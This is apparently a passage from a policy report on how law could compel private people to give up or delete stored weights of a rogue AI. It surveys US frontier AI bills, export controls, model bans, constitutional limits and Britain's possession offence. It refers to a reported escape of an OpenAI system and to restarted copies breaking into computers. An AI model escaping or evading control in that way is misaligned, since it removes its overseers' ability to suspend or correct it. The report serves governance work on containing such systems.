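American law deals mostly with developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI before it in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft and would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI disclosed the July escape, and it would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Neither account mentions a duty for a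 private person who has a copy of a model on a disk.

American states have already passed similar laws, which cover only the most advanced models and carry small civil penalties, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined require security measures such as protecting weights against unauthorised access. These requirements apply to developers and don't oblige anyone else who has the weights to return them.

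Older laws cover some people who hold stored weights. Under the US Economic Espionage Act, it can be a crime to possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen, intending to benefit someone other than the owner, and knowing that this will harm the owner. The Act could apply to a criminal who buys a developer's stolen weights. It is harder to apply if the weights have been public for months, because they are arguably no longer secret, and it doesn't apply if the rogue AI was an open-weight model. Hacking laws apply once a restarted copy breaks into other computers, but running the model on one's own machine doesn't violate them.

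Export controls can restrict who receives a model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for giving any foreign person access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar order could make it illegal to send a rogue AI's weights abroad, but it would not apply to an American who simply kept them. Khawam argues that developers lose control once weights are public, after which export controls work only if applied at the right chokepoints.

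A government could ban a specific model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers the objection that such a ban would stop only law-abiding users. People get weights from platforms like Hugging Face and run them on servers from companies like Amazon, and an American ban can reach both. MacCarthy accepts that dangerous models would survive underground, as stolen credit cards do. A ban would deter most holders who are only slightly willing to run the model, but not a devoted one with a copy on a private disk and their own hardware.

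The US Constitution might limit such a ban. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights as speech. But they consider restrictions on releasing open models a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication that American courts rarely allow. A law against keeping or running the weights of one model that had already caused harm would restrict publication much less, and might be easier to defend.

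Britain has gone further and outlawed possession of one kind of AI model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a program or file made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section had not come into force by August 2026. It shows how a legislature could write a possession offence for weights, though it has nothing to do with rogue AI. People have a defence if they didn't know what the file was and had no reason to suspect it, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting company that didn't know about the file is also not liable if it removes it promptly on finding out. According to a government factsheet on the Act, ministers can permit suitable organisations to hold such models for testing.

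A rogue AI offence with the same provisions would protect an administrator who finds an unlabelled folder in an old backup, and would let an approved institute study the weights. It would also give holders who are slightly willing to restart the AI a reason to delete their copies promptly.
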